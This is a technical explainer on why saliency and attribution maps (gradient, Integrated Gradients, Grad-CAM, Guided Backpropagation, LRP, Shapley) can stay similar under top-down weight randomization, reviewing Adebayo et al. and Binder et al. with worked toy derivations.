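# Why attribution maps can stay similar when only a network's top layers are randomized

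## What top-down randomization changes and what it leaves in place

An attribution map scores each input feature of a machine learning model by how much that feature contributed to one output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the output is usually a logit, the raw score for one class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Researchers lay the map, often called a saliency map or heatmap, over the image to see whether a network that labels it "junco" (a small songbird) relied on the bird or on the branch under it. A plausible map is only weak evidence that the network relied on the bird, because a procedure that only traced outlines would highlight the bird too.

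One common test replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down towards the input, and recomputes the attribution map after each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should change, but sometimes it barely does. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) gives a recent example on VGG16, an older image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. After the last three layers were randomized, the maps from a method named SplitLRP still had a Spearman rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, meaning that both maps ranked the pixels in almost exactly the same order. The method may ignore the network altogether, or it may correctly reflect the 13 layers that were not randomized. The similarity score alone does not separate the two cases.

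### The attribution methods in question

Six methods recur in the debate. Write x for the input and S(x) for the class score.

- The gradient map is ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the score moves when a pixel changes slightly.
- Gradient × Input multiplies that gradient by the input, pixel by pixel: x ⊙ ∂S/∂x.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄, typically a black image, to x, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two: (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.
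- Grad-CAM, from *Grad-CAM* (2016), works at the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each feature map Aᵏ of that layer to get a weight αₖ, and keeps the positive part of Σ αₖAᵏ as a coarse map.
- Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU (the unit that outputs max(0, z)) on the way back.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes the output score back through the layers in proportion to each input's contribution, so that the scores in every layer add up to the output.

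LRP is a family of rules. One of them, ε-LRP, gives the same map as Gradient × Input in a ReLU network without additive bias terms. Older results for Gradient × Input therefore also apply to ε-LRP in such networks, but not necessarily to the LRP rules that later papers use on deep convolutional networks.

### The cascade

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test that later work adopted. The main network tested was Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet photos, with a top-5 accuracy of 93.9 percent. The paper divides it into 17 blocks. The top block produces the logits. The next eleven, from mixed_7c down to mixed_5b, are "mixed" blocks, each with filters of several sizes. The bottom five are plain convolutions, and the lowest, conv2d_1a_3x3, receives the image.

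The procedure randomizes the network one block at a time, from the top down. The first stage re-initializes the logits block with values from a truncated normal distribution (a bell curve with its tails cut off). The second stage does the same to mixed_7c and leaves the logits block random, and later stages continue down the network. Within an Inception block, the procedure resets everything trainable: filter weights, biases and batch-normalization variables. Each stage ends by recomputing the map for the same image and comparing it with the map from the fully trained network. Drawing from a uniform distribution gave the same results, so the shape of the noise does not seem to matter much.

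A little notation makes it easier to see what each stage leaves alone. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, split the partly randomized network into two functions:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

Here φ is the part of the network below the randomized layers. It keeps its trained weights and turns the image into features. The randomized part, g, turns those features into the output. Each stage of the cascade moves one block from φ to g.

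| Lowest block randomized so far | Blocks in g (random) | Blocks in φ (trained) |
|---|---|---|
| logits | 1 | 16 |
| mixed_7a | 4 | 13 |
| mixed_6a | 9 | 8 |
| mixed_5b | 12 | 5 |
| conv2d_2a_3x3 | 16 | 1 |
| conv2d_1a_3x3 | 17 | 0 |

The gradient map shows what the split means for an attribution. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂x = J_φ(x)ᵀ ∇g(φ(x)),

where J_φ(x) is the matrix of derivatives of φ's features with respect to the pixels and ∇g is the gradient of the output with respect to those features. Redrawing the weights of g changes the second factor. The first factor is exactly what it was in the trained network, because neither the image nor φ has changed. At the logits stage, J_φ still contains the work of 16 trained blocks. A map from that stage is a joint product of trained and random weights, even for a method as simple as the gradient.

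At the last stage φ is empty, so it passes the raw pixels on unchanged and J_φ is the identity matrix. The comparison is then between a trained network and an untrained one of the same architecture. With no trained lower layers left, any remaining similarity must come from the image, the architecture or the formula of the map. Papers report similarity at different stages, so the same score can mean different things in different papers. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports it at full randomization, with all convolutional and linear layers of a ResNet-50 re-initialized, while *Hidden Monotonicity* stops after randomizing three layers of VGG16.

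Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time, keeping all the others at their trained values, so that a change in the map could be traced to that layer. A cascade doesn't isolate a single layer's effect, because by the time mixed_6a is random, eight blocks above it are random as well. The two designs match only at the first step, where both randomize just the logits block. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, lists both among the usual forms of the test, along with randomizing the whole network at once and running the cascade from the bottom up. A bottom-up cascade randomizes the layers nearest the image first, while the layers above them are still trained.

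### What the 2018 experiments found

Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1, which discards its overall magnitude, before measuring similarity. They computed Spearman rank correlation on both signed maps, which distinguish positive from negative contributions, and unsigned maps, which keep only absolute values. For the ImageNet maps, they also computed SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch using their means, variances and covariance, and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize the direction of local edges.

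Whether the maps were signed or unsigned determined much of the result. Suppose randomization keeps the magnitude of every pixel's score but picks its sign by coin toss. The unsigned rank correlation is then exactly 1 and the signed one is close to 0. Both values are correct, because the unsigned correlation ignores the signs that randomization changed.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed under the cascade. Guided Backpropagation maps did not change on any architecture or data set in the study, however much of the network was random, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which is the pixelwise product of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. For example, for a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps with the trained weights and with completely random ones.

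Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input fell in between. The outline of the junco stayed visible after several blocks were randomized, and the unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and the histogram score all reflected the resemblance. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The authors attribute the surviving structure largely to the input, which multiplies the gradient in both formulas.

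How sensitive a method appears to randomization depends on the similarity score, which complicates the usual summary that gradients and Grad-CAM pass and Guided Backpropagation fails. In the plots of Adebayo and colleagues, the signed correlation curves of the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients coincide on Inception v3. By that score the three are equally sensitive to the weights, and Integrated Gradients looks worse than the gradient only on the other scores. Grad-CAM's SSIM curve is at the top of the plot, clustered with those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so all three would fail if judged by SSIM alone.

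Randomizing one layer at a time gave similar results. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same whichever layer was randomized, and Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input maps still showed the structure of the input.

All of this evidence dates from 2018 and concerns vision models that were current then. Besides the Inception networks, the study used a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). MNIST images are mostly black background, which tends to raise unsigned scores for any map that multiplies by the input. The results provide little direct evidence about transformers or later attribution methods.

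"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" argues that anyone debugging a network needs a map that responds to its parameters, because the parameters encode what the network learned. Its smallest example is the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. From these findings and a second test, which compared maps after networks were retrained on randomly permuted labels, the paper concludes that methods failing its tests are "incapable of supporting tasks that require explanations that are faithful to the model". It likens the worst cases to edge detectors. The paper describes itself as a stepping stone towards more rigorous evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

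For Guided Backpropagation the inference looks strong, because its maps did not change even when every block was randomized. The inference is much weaker for a map that keeps part of its structure at mixed_7a, where 13 of the 17 blocks are still trained. The argument from debugging shows that a useful map must respond to the weights, but not how large the response should be when most of the weights are unchanged.

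### The lower layers as an explanation

The suspicion that lower layers account for the similarity dates back to the beginning of the test. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an earlier form of the cascade on 200 images per data set in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper later absorbed into the NeurIPS paper. They concluded, more harshly than the NeurIPS paper, that networks with random weights give maps visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. Even for the plain gradient, the rank correlation dropped at first and then stayed very steady through the middle blocks of Inception v3.

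Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped develop Integrated Gradients, pointed out in a short reply that the workshop paper had compared unsigned maps. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients on MNIST fell to 0.0 as more layers were randomized. The NeurIPS paper then reported correlations with and without signs, which is why its result for Integrated Gradients is split.

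The workshop paper also offered a hypothesis to explain the similarity. It split the network into lower layers g(x; γ) and upper layers f(·; θ), much as Binder and colleagues later did with different notation. It proposed that an explanation is proportional to h(g(x; γ)), where h stands for the details of the attribution method. This expression does not include the upper layers. In the abstract on Google's research site, Adebayo, Gilmer and Goodfellow state as a finding that explanations rely significantly on the network's lower-level features.

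The workshop paper concluded that a network's architecture acts as a strong prior, and that convolution picks up the low-level structure of an image even without training. Much of the support for this came from earlier work on untrained networks. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2011 that features from convolutional networks with random weights do surprisingly well when fed to a linear classifier. In 2016, Alain and Bengio got a test error of 2 percent on MNIST using features from a randomly initialized network, and the best features came from just after the first layer.

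The claim that architecture alone shapes the lower-level features is broader than the one critics of the test now make. If it is true, maps could stay similar through the last stage, when every weight is random. The critics' explanation relies on trained lower layers, so it covers only the stages at which φ still contains some. The two explanations also lead to different judgments of the method. The NeurIPS paper treated dependence on architecture as a limit on a map's usefulness, acceptable only where knowing the architecture is enough for the task.

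Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation. However, they argue that the intact layers still determine which input features can affect the output and where activations are large, which limits how much a faithful map can change. If so, a similarity score can show whether randomization affected a map, but it cannot rank methods that pass this test.

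## What the intact layers require of a faithful map

One reason to expect similar maps is that the intact layers discard some information about the input. In a photograph of a person holding up a fish in front of a lake, the water is nearly uniform, and the features that φ computes from it hardly depend on the exact value of any one pixel. The layers above φ receive only those features, so they cannot recover a difference that φ has removed, whether they are trained or random. A faithful map reflects what its model does with the input, so it should show little on the lake both before and after randomization.

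### The argument in two steps

Binder and colleagues make this into a short formal argument. Suppose φ does not respond to an input feature xᵢ, so that changing xᵢ leaves φ(x) as it was. Then g(φ(x)) stays the same too, because a function returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. The size, depth and weights of g play no part. The second step is about the attribution method: a faithful one gives a score of 0 to any feature to which the model does not respond, known as a null feature or dummy. Together the steps give

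φ does not respond to xᵢ ⇒ g∘φ does not respond to xᵢ, for every g ⇒ the score of xᵢ is small, for every g,

where g∘φ is the whole network, φ followed by g. The trained top layers and every random replacement are all choices of g, so their maps share the low scores that originate in φ. This is where Binder and colleagues get their limit on how much a faithful map can change. Past that limit, they argue, only a less faithful map, such as a noisy one, could do better on the test.

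A made-up network with four pixels shows how far the argument reaches. Let φ compute three features,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₂), h₃ = ReLU(0.01x₃),

and let g be the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃. Pixel 4 does not enter any feature. Where all three ReLUs are active, the gradient map is (w₁, 2w₂ − w₁, 0.01w₃, 0).

| Weights of g | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
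| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −1 | 3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (2, 1, −1) | 2 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 300) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Pixel 4 scores 0 in every row, as it must, but the other pixels' scores can change. Pixel 1 switches sign, and pixel 2 goes from the highest score in the second row to 0 in the third, where its effects through h₁ and h₂ cancel. So a pixel to which φ does not respond has to score low, but one to which φ responds strongly can score high or low, with either sign.

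In the last row, a large weight turns the faint response to pixel 3 into the highest score on the map. The size of φ's response does limit what g can do with it. Write sᵢ for the norm of φ's response to pixel i, that is, sᵢ = √(Σₖ(∂φₖ/∂xᵢ)²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|∂f/∂xᵢ| ≤ sᵢ‖∇g(φ(x))‖.

A weak response therefore limits how large a pixel's gradient can be, but the pixel can still outrank others whose gradients fall well below their own limits. If the weights of g are independent normal draws with equal spread, pixel 3 gets a larger absolute gradient than pixel 1 in only about 0.6 percent of draws. Training, however, adjusts weights to reduce the loss, so it may put a large weight on a faint but informative feature. A faithful map of the trained network would then highlight a region that is dark in the maps of nearly all the randomized networks.

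### Which methods give null features a score of zero

Binder and colleagues name Integrated Gradients, LRP, and methods derived from the Shapley value as having the property required for the second step. The guarantee is stronger for some of these methods than for others, and they do not all define "does not respond" in the same way.

Integrated Gradients has the clearest guarantee, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls Sensitivity(b): if a function does not depend mathematically on a variable, the attribution to that variable is always zero. The method integrates the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, and a variable with no effect has a gradient of zero everywhere on that path, so its attribution is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such axioms, finds that the plain gradient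 also satisfies Sensitivity(b).

Integrated Gradients, however, can give a feature a nonzero score even when the gradient at the input is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at the input is 0, but Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1, the whole change in the output. If φ contains features that saturate in this way, a pixel can look null in a gradient map and still score highly under Integrated Gradients. Identifying the null features for a particular map therefore requires the notion of response that map uses.

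The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the average change in the outcome when a player joins, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. Under its null-player axiom, a player gets nothing if joining never changes the outcome, whichever other players have already joined. The first step of the argument also applies here. If adding xᵢ never changes φ's features, it never changes the output of any g either.

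*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that how much protection the axiom gives depends on how one represents absent features. One version sets them to fixed baseline values and gives null features a score of 0. Another averages the model's output over data points that agree with the input on the features present, and it can give credit to features the model ignores. In one example, the function is y² and does not depend on a second feature, x. The averaging version still gives x half of the credit, about 11.25 out of 22.5, because x = 5 occurs in the data only together with y = 5. In a linear model of diabetes progression, this version also gave non-zero scores to seven features that the model did not use.

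Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so the second version could credit a null pixel with its neighbour's effect. That credit would change when g changed, and the null-feature argument would not apply. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes exact Shapley values as not computable for large images and networks, so people use approximations for image classifiers, and these may not satisfy the axiom.

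LRP is the loosest case. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) gives the basic rule, LRP-0, as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ) Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the layer above, and wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j. A connection with zero weight has zᵢⱼ = 0 and passes on nothing. But a pixel can also be null because its effects cancel, even though each connection on the way has a non-zero weight. A small case, worked out here, shows what happens then. Let x₁ = x₂ = 1, and let the network compute a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ and h = a − b. The output h equals x₂ and does not depend on x₁. LRP-0 sends x₁ a relevance of +1 through a and −1 through b, which add up to the correct 0.

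The LRP-γ rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ, so the two amounts no longer cancel, and x₁ gets γ/(1 + 2γ) of the relevance, which is a third for γ = 1. In a cascade, this relevance would look like structure surviving from the lower layers. It would come from φ's weights without reflecting anything that φ computes.

Experiments suggest the property is fragile for other methods too. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) placed two small patches on an image of random noise and optimized the patches' pixels while keeping a trained ImageNet classifier fixed. The first patch activated the class to be explained. The second, the null patch, activated a different class, and a penalty kept it from changing the first class's output, whether or not the first patch was present. Over 1,000 such images, they measured the score given to the null patch relative to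 the total, where lower is better. Grad-CAM averaged 0.135, Integrated Gradients 0.534, the plain gradient 0.835, and DeepSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, 1.03. They did not test LRP.

These results do not refute the theorems, because the second patch was null only as a whole and only when compared with noise. Single pixels inside it could still have non-zero gradients. The patch was also not null for the lower layers, which must respond to it if it activates another class. The experiment does suggest that several common methods give high scores to things that the lower layers detect but the explained output does not use. Such a map would keep more of its structure under top-down randomization than a faithful one.

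### The VGG-16 experiment

Binder and colleagues illustrate the argument with the pretrained VGG-16 from torchvision, a standard library of vision models. They kept the network from the input up to layer 12, redrew the remaining weights with five different random seeds, and computed LRP maps for three ImageNet photographs. The maps explain the logits for "tench" (a freshwater fish), "golf ball" and "church". The LRP set-up combined several rules:

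- the zᴮ-rule, designed for pixel values with a fixed range, in the first layer
- LRP-γ in the convolutional layers, with γ falling exponentially from 1.0 to 0.01
- redistribution in proportion to squared activations in the pooling layers
- LRP-0 in the fully connected layers.

Much of the maps' layout survived randomization. Both before and after, pixels with positive or negative relevance lay on the person's face and hat, the outline of the fish and the contours of the fingers. In the golf picture, they lay on the flagstick, the ball and the hole. The surface of the lake, the skin and the grass were irrelevant both times.

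To see whether φ was responsible, they also made a map without the classifier by summing the activations at layer 12 and explaining that sum. The lake, the grass and other uniform surfaces already had low scores in this map, and the map as a whole resembled those of the full network. But the sum is also a choice of g, with every weight equal to 1, as in the first row of the four-pixel table. The comparison therefore doesn't fully isolate φ, because it still includes a top layer, though a very simple one that has learned nothing about fish or golf.

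The evidence is visual and limited to one network, one attribution method, three photographs and fifteen randomized maps. Binder and colleagues write that the similarity scores stay significantly above zero, especially with absolute values, but they give no numbers for this experiment. They also report observing the correlation with φ's own map, again without giving a number.

A more serious gap is the lack of a control that also randomizes φ. The regions that stayed dark are smooth surfaces, which a simple edge detector would also leave dark. The pictures are consistent with the null-feature argument, but equally consistent with the maps depending mostly on the image.

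The paper does not define "layer 12", so it is also unclear how much of the network was random. Torchvision's numbering includes ReLU and pooling steps. By that count, φ would contain only five or six of the 13 convolutional layers, and the surviving structure would be striking. If the number refers only to convolutional layers, φ contains 12 of the 13, and similar maps are much less surprising.

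### Weak responses are not null features

Strictly, the argument covers only features to which φ does not respond at all, and photographs contain few of them. Each pixel feeds into many units in a convolutional network. A pixel is null at a given input only if inactive ReLUs block every route from it to φ's output, or if the effects along the open routes cancel exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi use a stricter formal definition, under which the output must stay the same for any two values of the feature, whatever the values of all the others. Convolutional filters slide over the whole image, so hardly any pixel will meet that definition, and even smooth water produces weak responses.

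The two-step argument therefore does not cover the lake on its own. A weak response cannot support a conclusion about every possible g, as the weight of 300 in the four-pixel network shows, but it can support one about most random choices of g, given some assumption about how the weights are drawn. Binder and colleagues supply such an assumption in a separate theorem on large activations.

The same difficulty affects a remedy they propose, which is to measure the change in a map only on features to which the model is not invariant. To find these, one attributes the activations of an intermediate layer to the input and keeps the features with non-zero scores. On a photograph, this filter may remove hardly any features. A user would probably have to set a threshold above zero, and the similarity score would then depend partly on that threshold.

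Their claim that only a less faithful map could change further holds for a map that has already changed as much as the model has, but the null-feature argument doesn't show when a map has reached that point. Among the pixels to which φ does respond, a faithful map's ranking and signs may change completely, and the argument sets no minimum for how similar the map should remain there.

### How much similarity a random linear layer leaves

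The simplest version of the problem does give a number. The derivation that follows is made here and does not come from Binder and colleagues. Let the randomized part be a single linear layer,

f(x) = Σₖ wₖφₖ(x),

with independent normal weights of mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The gradient at pixel i is Σₖ wₖ ∂φₖ/∂xᵢ. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, so this gradient has mean 0 and standard deviation σsᵢ, where sᵢ is again the norm of φ's response to the pixel. One can write it as σsᵢzᵢ, with zᵢ a standard normal variable. The intact layers set the typical size of each pixel's score, and the random weights decide its sign and exact value.

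Redrawing the weights gives a new map, σsᵢzᵢ′, with the same sᵢ and a newly drawn zᵢ′. If we assume the pixels are independent given their sᵢ, the average product of the two signed maps across pixels is proportional to the average of sᵢ² times the means of zᵢ and zᵢ′. Both means are 0, so the signed maps are uncorrelated.

Absolute values behave differently, because |zᵢ| has a mean of √(2/π) and not 0. Let c be the standard deviation of sᵢ across the image divided by its mean, so that c measures how unevenly φ responds. In units where σ and the mean of sᵢ are both 1, the covariance of the two absolute maps is (2/π)c², and each map has a variance of 1 + c² − 2/π. Their correlation is therefore

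(2/π)c² / (1 + c² − 2/π).

| c | Signed maps, two draws | Absolute maps, two draws | Absolute map of one draw against sᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

If φ responded equally to every pixel, c would be 0 and the absolute maps would be uncorrelated. As the response becomes more uneven, the correlation rises towards 2/π, or about 0.64. Exactly null pixels contribute to this rise but are not necessary for it. For example, c = 2 for an image in which four-fifths of the pixels are null and φ responds equally to the rest. An image with no null pixels can also have c = 2 if φ responds unevenly enough to its pixels.

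The gradient describes a linear layer exactly, so the similarity in the third column can't be explained by the method ignoring the model. The absolute maps still correlate at around 0.5 even though every weight in g is new. The toy case also shows the difference between signed and unsigned scores that Adebayo and colleagues found for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the surviving structure to the input, but an uneven φ would produce some of it even without multiplying by the input.

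Beyond the plain gradient, the calculation also holds for any method under which the map of a weighted sum of functions is the weighted sum of their maps. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property Linearity, and Integrated Gradients has it. The method's score for pixel i on the feature φₖ then replaces the derivative ∂φₖ/∂xᵢ in sᵢ. For Gradient × Input, this multiplies sᵢ by |xᵢ|, so dark backgrounds usually raise c. The formula does not cover LRP-γ, which treats positive and negative weights differently.

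Anyone with the network can estimate sᵢ for a gradient map by drawing a few hundred random weight vectors, computing the gradient of Σₖ wₖφₖ(x) for each, and dividing the root mean square of those gradients at each pixel by σ. With 200 draws, the typical error is about 5 percent per pixel.

The table's figures depend on strong assumptions, and the least realistic is that pixels are independent. Neighbouring pixels feed the same features, and their gradients tend to rise and fall together. In the extreme case, all pixels affect φ along one direction. Every draw of the weights then gives the same map up to a constant factor, so the absolute maps correlate perfectly and the signed correlation is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signed correlation still averages zero over draws, but a single pair of maps can be far from that average, which is a good reason to use several seeds, as Binder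 and colleagues did.

The third column also treats the trained top layer as another random draw. This doesn't affect the result for signed maps, because any set of new weights is as likely as the same set with all signs reversed, and reversing the signs reverses the correlation. The average is therefore zero whatever the trained weights are. For absolute maps, the expected correlation with a randomized map is about ρ times the figure in the last column, where ρ is the correlation between the absolute trained map and sᵢ. With c = 1, a trained layer that relies mainly on φ's strong responses, with ρ = 0.9, would give 0.61, while one that has learned to use faint responses, with ρ = 0.2, would give 0.14.

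These are ordinary (Pearson) correlations, and the ceiling of 0.64 does not apply to the Spearman rank correlations that most papers report. If sᵢ varies over many orders of magnitude, it largely determines the ranking of the pixels, and the rank correlation of absolute maps can approach 1. The table therefore does not rule out a rank correlation as high as the 1.00 reported for SplitLRP, but it does not explain that result, because SplitLRP is not a gradient map and g had three layers in that experiment. Unlike a single linear layer, a g with several layers contains ReLUs that switch on or off depending on the activations it receives from φ.

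## Why strongly activated regions keep dominating

The null-feature argument doesn't cover regions like the lake, where φ's response is weak but not zero. For these regions, Binder and colleagues look at activations, the numbers that φ's units output for a given image. Suppose the units covering the fish have large activations and those covering the lake have small ones. They argue that new random weights above φ are unlikely to reverse this difference, so the fish should stay prominent in the map.

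### One neuron with new weights

The argument rests on their Theorem 2, which concerns a single neuron. Its inputs are two groups of non-negative activations, a group of large ones X_L and a group of small ones X_S, where every member of X_L is at least K times as large as every member of X_S. Each input gets an independent weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. L is the summed contribution of the large activations, Σwx over X_L, and S is the same sum over X_S. The theorem bounds how often S overtakes L.

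Both sums are normal with mean 0, and they are independent because no weight appears in both. Each has standard deviation σ√(Σx²), with Σx² taken over its own group. Let γ₁ be the standard deviation of S divided by that of L.

Dividing each sum by its own standard deviation gives two independent standard normal variables. Treated as coordinates, they define a point in the plane whose direction from the origin is equally likely to be any angle. The ratio S/L is γ₁ times the tangent of that angle, and the tangent of a uniformly random angle follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal. When L is positive, the angle lies between −90 and 90 degrees, and S exceeds L if the angle is above arctan(1/γ₁). So

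P(S ≥ L, given L > 0) = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(1/γ₁).

The last step removes the individual activations. The sum of squares in X_S is at most |X_S| times the square of its largest member, and the sum in X_L is at least |X_L| times the square of its smallest. This gives γ₁ ≤ γ/K, with γ = √(|X_S|/|X_L|), and therefore

P ≤ 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K/γ).

The theorem states this as an equality, but the proof gives an upper bound, which is reached when all activations within each group are equal and the two groups differ by exactly K. The spread σ cancels, so the scale of the new weights does not matter. Their exact distribution hardly matters either if the neuron has hundreds of inputs, because sums of many independent weights are close to normal.

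| K | Small activations per large one | S exceeds L, given L > 0 | S exceeds L in absolute value | S exceeds L per input, given L > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6% | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | 9 | 17% | 34% | 2% |
| 2 | 9 | 31% | 63% | 5% |

The third column gives the theorem's probability, which is conditional on the large group contributing positively, as it does in half of all draws. Comparing absolute contributions doubles this probability, because S can then exceed L in magnitude whether S is positive or negative. The doubled figure also applies to neurons that are active after the ReLU. With K = 5 and equal groups, the small group contributes more than the large one in about 13 percent of active neurons, and in half of those the large group contributes negatively.

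In the last row, the small group is more likely than not to contribute more in absolute terms, even though its members are half as large. The bound passes 50 percent when the small activations outnumber the large ones by more than K² to 1, which is 4 to 1 for K = 2 and 25 to 1 for K = 5. Because of the heavy tails, the probability shrinks only in proportion to 1/K for large K, so with equal groups K has to be about 32 before the probability falls to 1 percent.

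The theorem's title refers to the "average contribution" of each group, but its formula compares sums. For averages, Binder and colleagues derive the same bound with γ inverted, which gives the last column. The smaller activations are then at a disadvantage if they outnumber the large ones, because positive and negative contributions cancel in a large group and pull its average towards zero. Binder and colleagues relate this version to two regions of a map with the same average colour intensity per pixel.

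### How unequal activations are in trained networks

The bound is only useful if real layers contain large gaps between activations. Binder, Weber and colleagues checked this on three trained image classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) in the supplement to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. For each image, they pooled all of a layer's activations across positions and channels and estimated 18 quantiles between 0.1 and 0.95. They averaged each quantile over 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set.

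The large group contains the activations above a high quantile (0.85, 0.9 or 0.95), and the small group contains those below a low quantile (0.1 to 0.5). K is the high quantile value divided by the low one, and γ depends on the sizes of the groups. For the top 5 percent of activations against the bottom 50 percent, γ is √(0.5/0.05), or about 3.2, and the 0.95 quantile must be about 20 times the median for the bound to fall to 5 percent. For the top 15 percent against the bottom 10 percent, a K of about 5 is enough.

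Binder and colleagues plot the bound layer by layer and describe the probabilities as "rather low", but give no range in the text. In some layers, such as levels 9 and 12 of ResNet-50, the curves are almost flat at zero because the activations are sparse, with the lower half very close to zero. Most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have at least 30 percent zero activations, and EfficientNet-B0 has at least 20 percent from layer 11 onwards. EfficientNet-B0's activation function, Swish, can output negative numbers, which the theorem does not allow, but this restriction matters little because the proof depends only on the squares of the activations.

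Sparsity makes the result more secure but less informative, because an activation of exactly zero contributes nothing under any weight, and no theorem about random weights is needed to show that. The check also compares only the top 5 percent with the bottom 50 percent, which leaves out the 45 percent in between. To dominate the output, the top group would have to outweigh those as well.

For example, suppose a layer's inputs to the ReLU follow a standard normal distribution, as they roughly would after a random layer. Half of the activations are then zero, and the theorem's probability for the top 5 percent against the bottom 50 percent is 0. But the top 5 percent account for only about 44 percent of the sum of squares. The probability that all the other activations together outweigh them is 27 percent, or 54 percent when comparing absolute values. Each strong activation therefore contributes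 far more than a typical weak one, but the strong ones as a group contribute only about as much as all the others combined.

The averages also hide differences between images and, because they pool over positions, between regions. The three networks do not include VGG-16, which was used for the LRP maps of the fish and the golf ball.

### From activations to attribution scores

Theorem 2 describes the forward pass and does not mention attribution. To connect it to maps, Binder and colleagues use a monotonicity property. Suppose activations xᵢ and xⱼ feed one neuron y and nothing else, and y has positive relevance. The property is

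wᵢxᵢ ≥ wⱼxⱼ > 0 implies |R(xᵢ)| ≥ |R(xⱼ)|,

where R is the attribution score. An input that contributes more to the neuron gets at least as large a score. The supplement proves this for three methods:

- Gradient × Input gives xᵢ the score wᵢxᵢ times a factor that is the same for every input of the neuron, so the scores have the same order as the contributions.
- For Shapley values, adding xᵢ to any set of inputs without xᵢ and xⱼ raises the neuron's total at least as much as adding xⱼ would. If the activation function never decreases, the output rises at least as much too. The proof takes this neuron's output as the function to explain.
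- LRP-β, a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately, divides the positive share of the relevance in proportion to the positive contributions.

Binder and colleagues conclude from the theorem and this property that the group of small activations is unlikely to reach the same sum of absolute scores as the group of large ones. This doesn't follow, because the theorem concerns signed sums, in which contributions cancel, whereas absolute scores only add up. For example, with Gradient × Input at a single neuron, the signed sums for 100 activations of 5 and 900 activations of 1 have standard deviations of 50σ and 30σ, which gives the theorem's 17 percent. But the average size of a weight is about 0.8σ, so, apart from the common factor, the absolute scores add up to about 400σ for the large activations and 720σ for the small ones. The small activations have the larger total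 in practically every draw.

The conclusion does hold for averages. In the same example, the average absolute score is 4σ for an input from the large group and 0.8σ for one from the small group. Strongly activated regions would still stand out because a viewer sees the brightness of each pixel, not totals, even though the weakly activated regions could hold most of the map's total relevance.

This also gives a rough estimate of the effect on a similarity score. For Gradient × Input with a random linear layer, each feature's score is its activation times a random weight, so the previous section's formula applies with the activation in place of sᵢ. With nine small activations for every large one, the absolute scores from two random draws correlate at about 0.43 when K = 5 and 0.11 when K = 2. The signed scores are again uncorrelated. Binder and colleagues likewise consider the test most misleading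 when it uses absolute scores.

As with the plain gradient, the trained map need not follow the same pattern as the random ones. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives an example in which two strongly activated features get zero relevance because a ReLU switches off the neuron they feed. For one strongly activating neuron in the same paper, activation and relevance correlate at 0.547. This is only one neuron, but the correlation suggests a real and fairly loose link, so a trained map may depart from the activation pattern much more than a random one does.

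### From one neuron to a stack of layers

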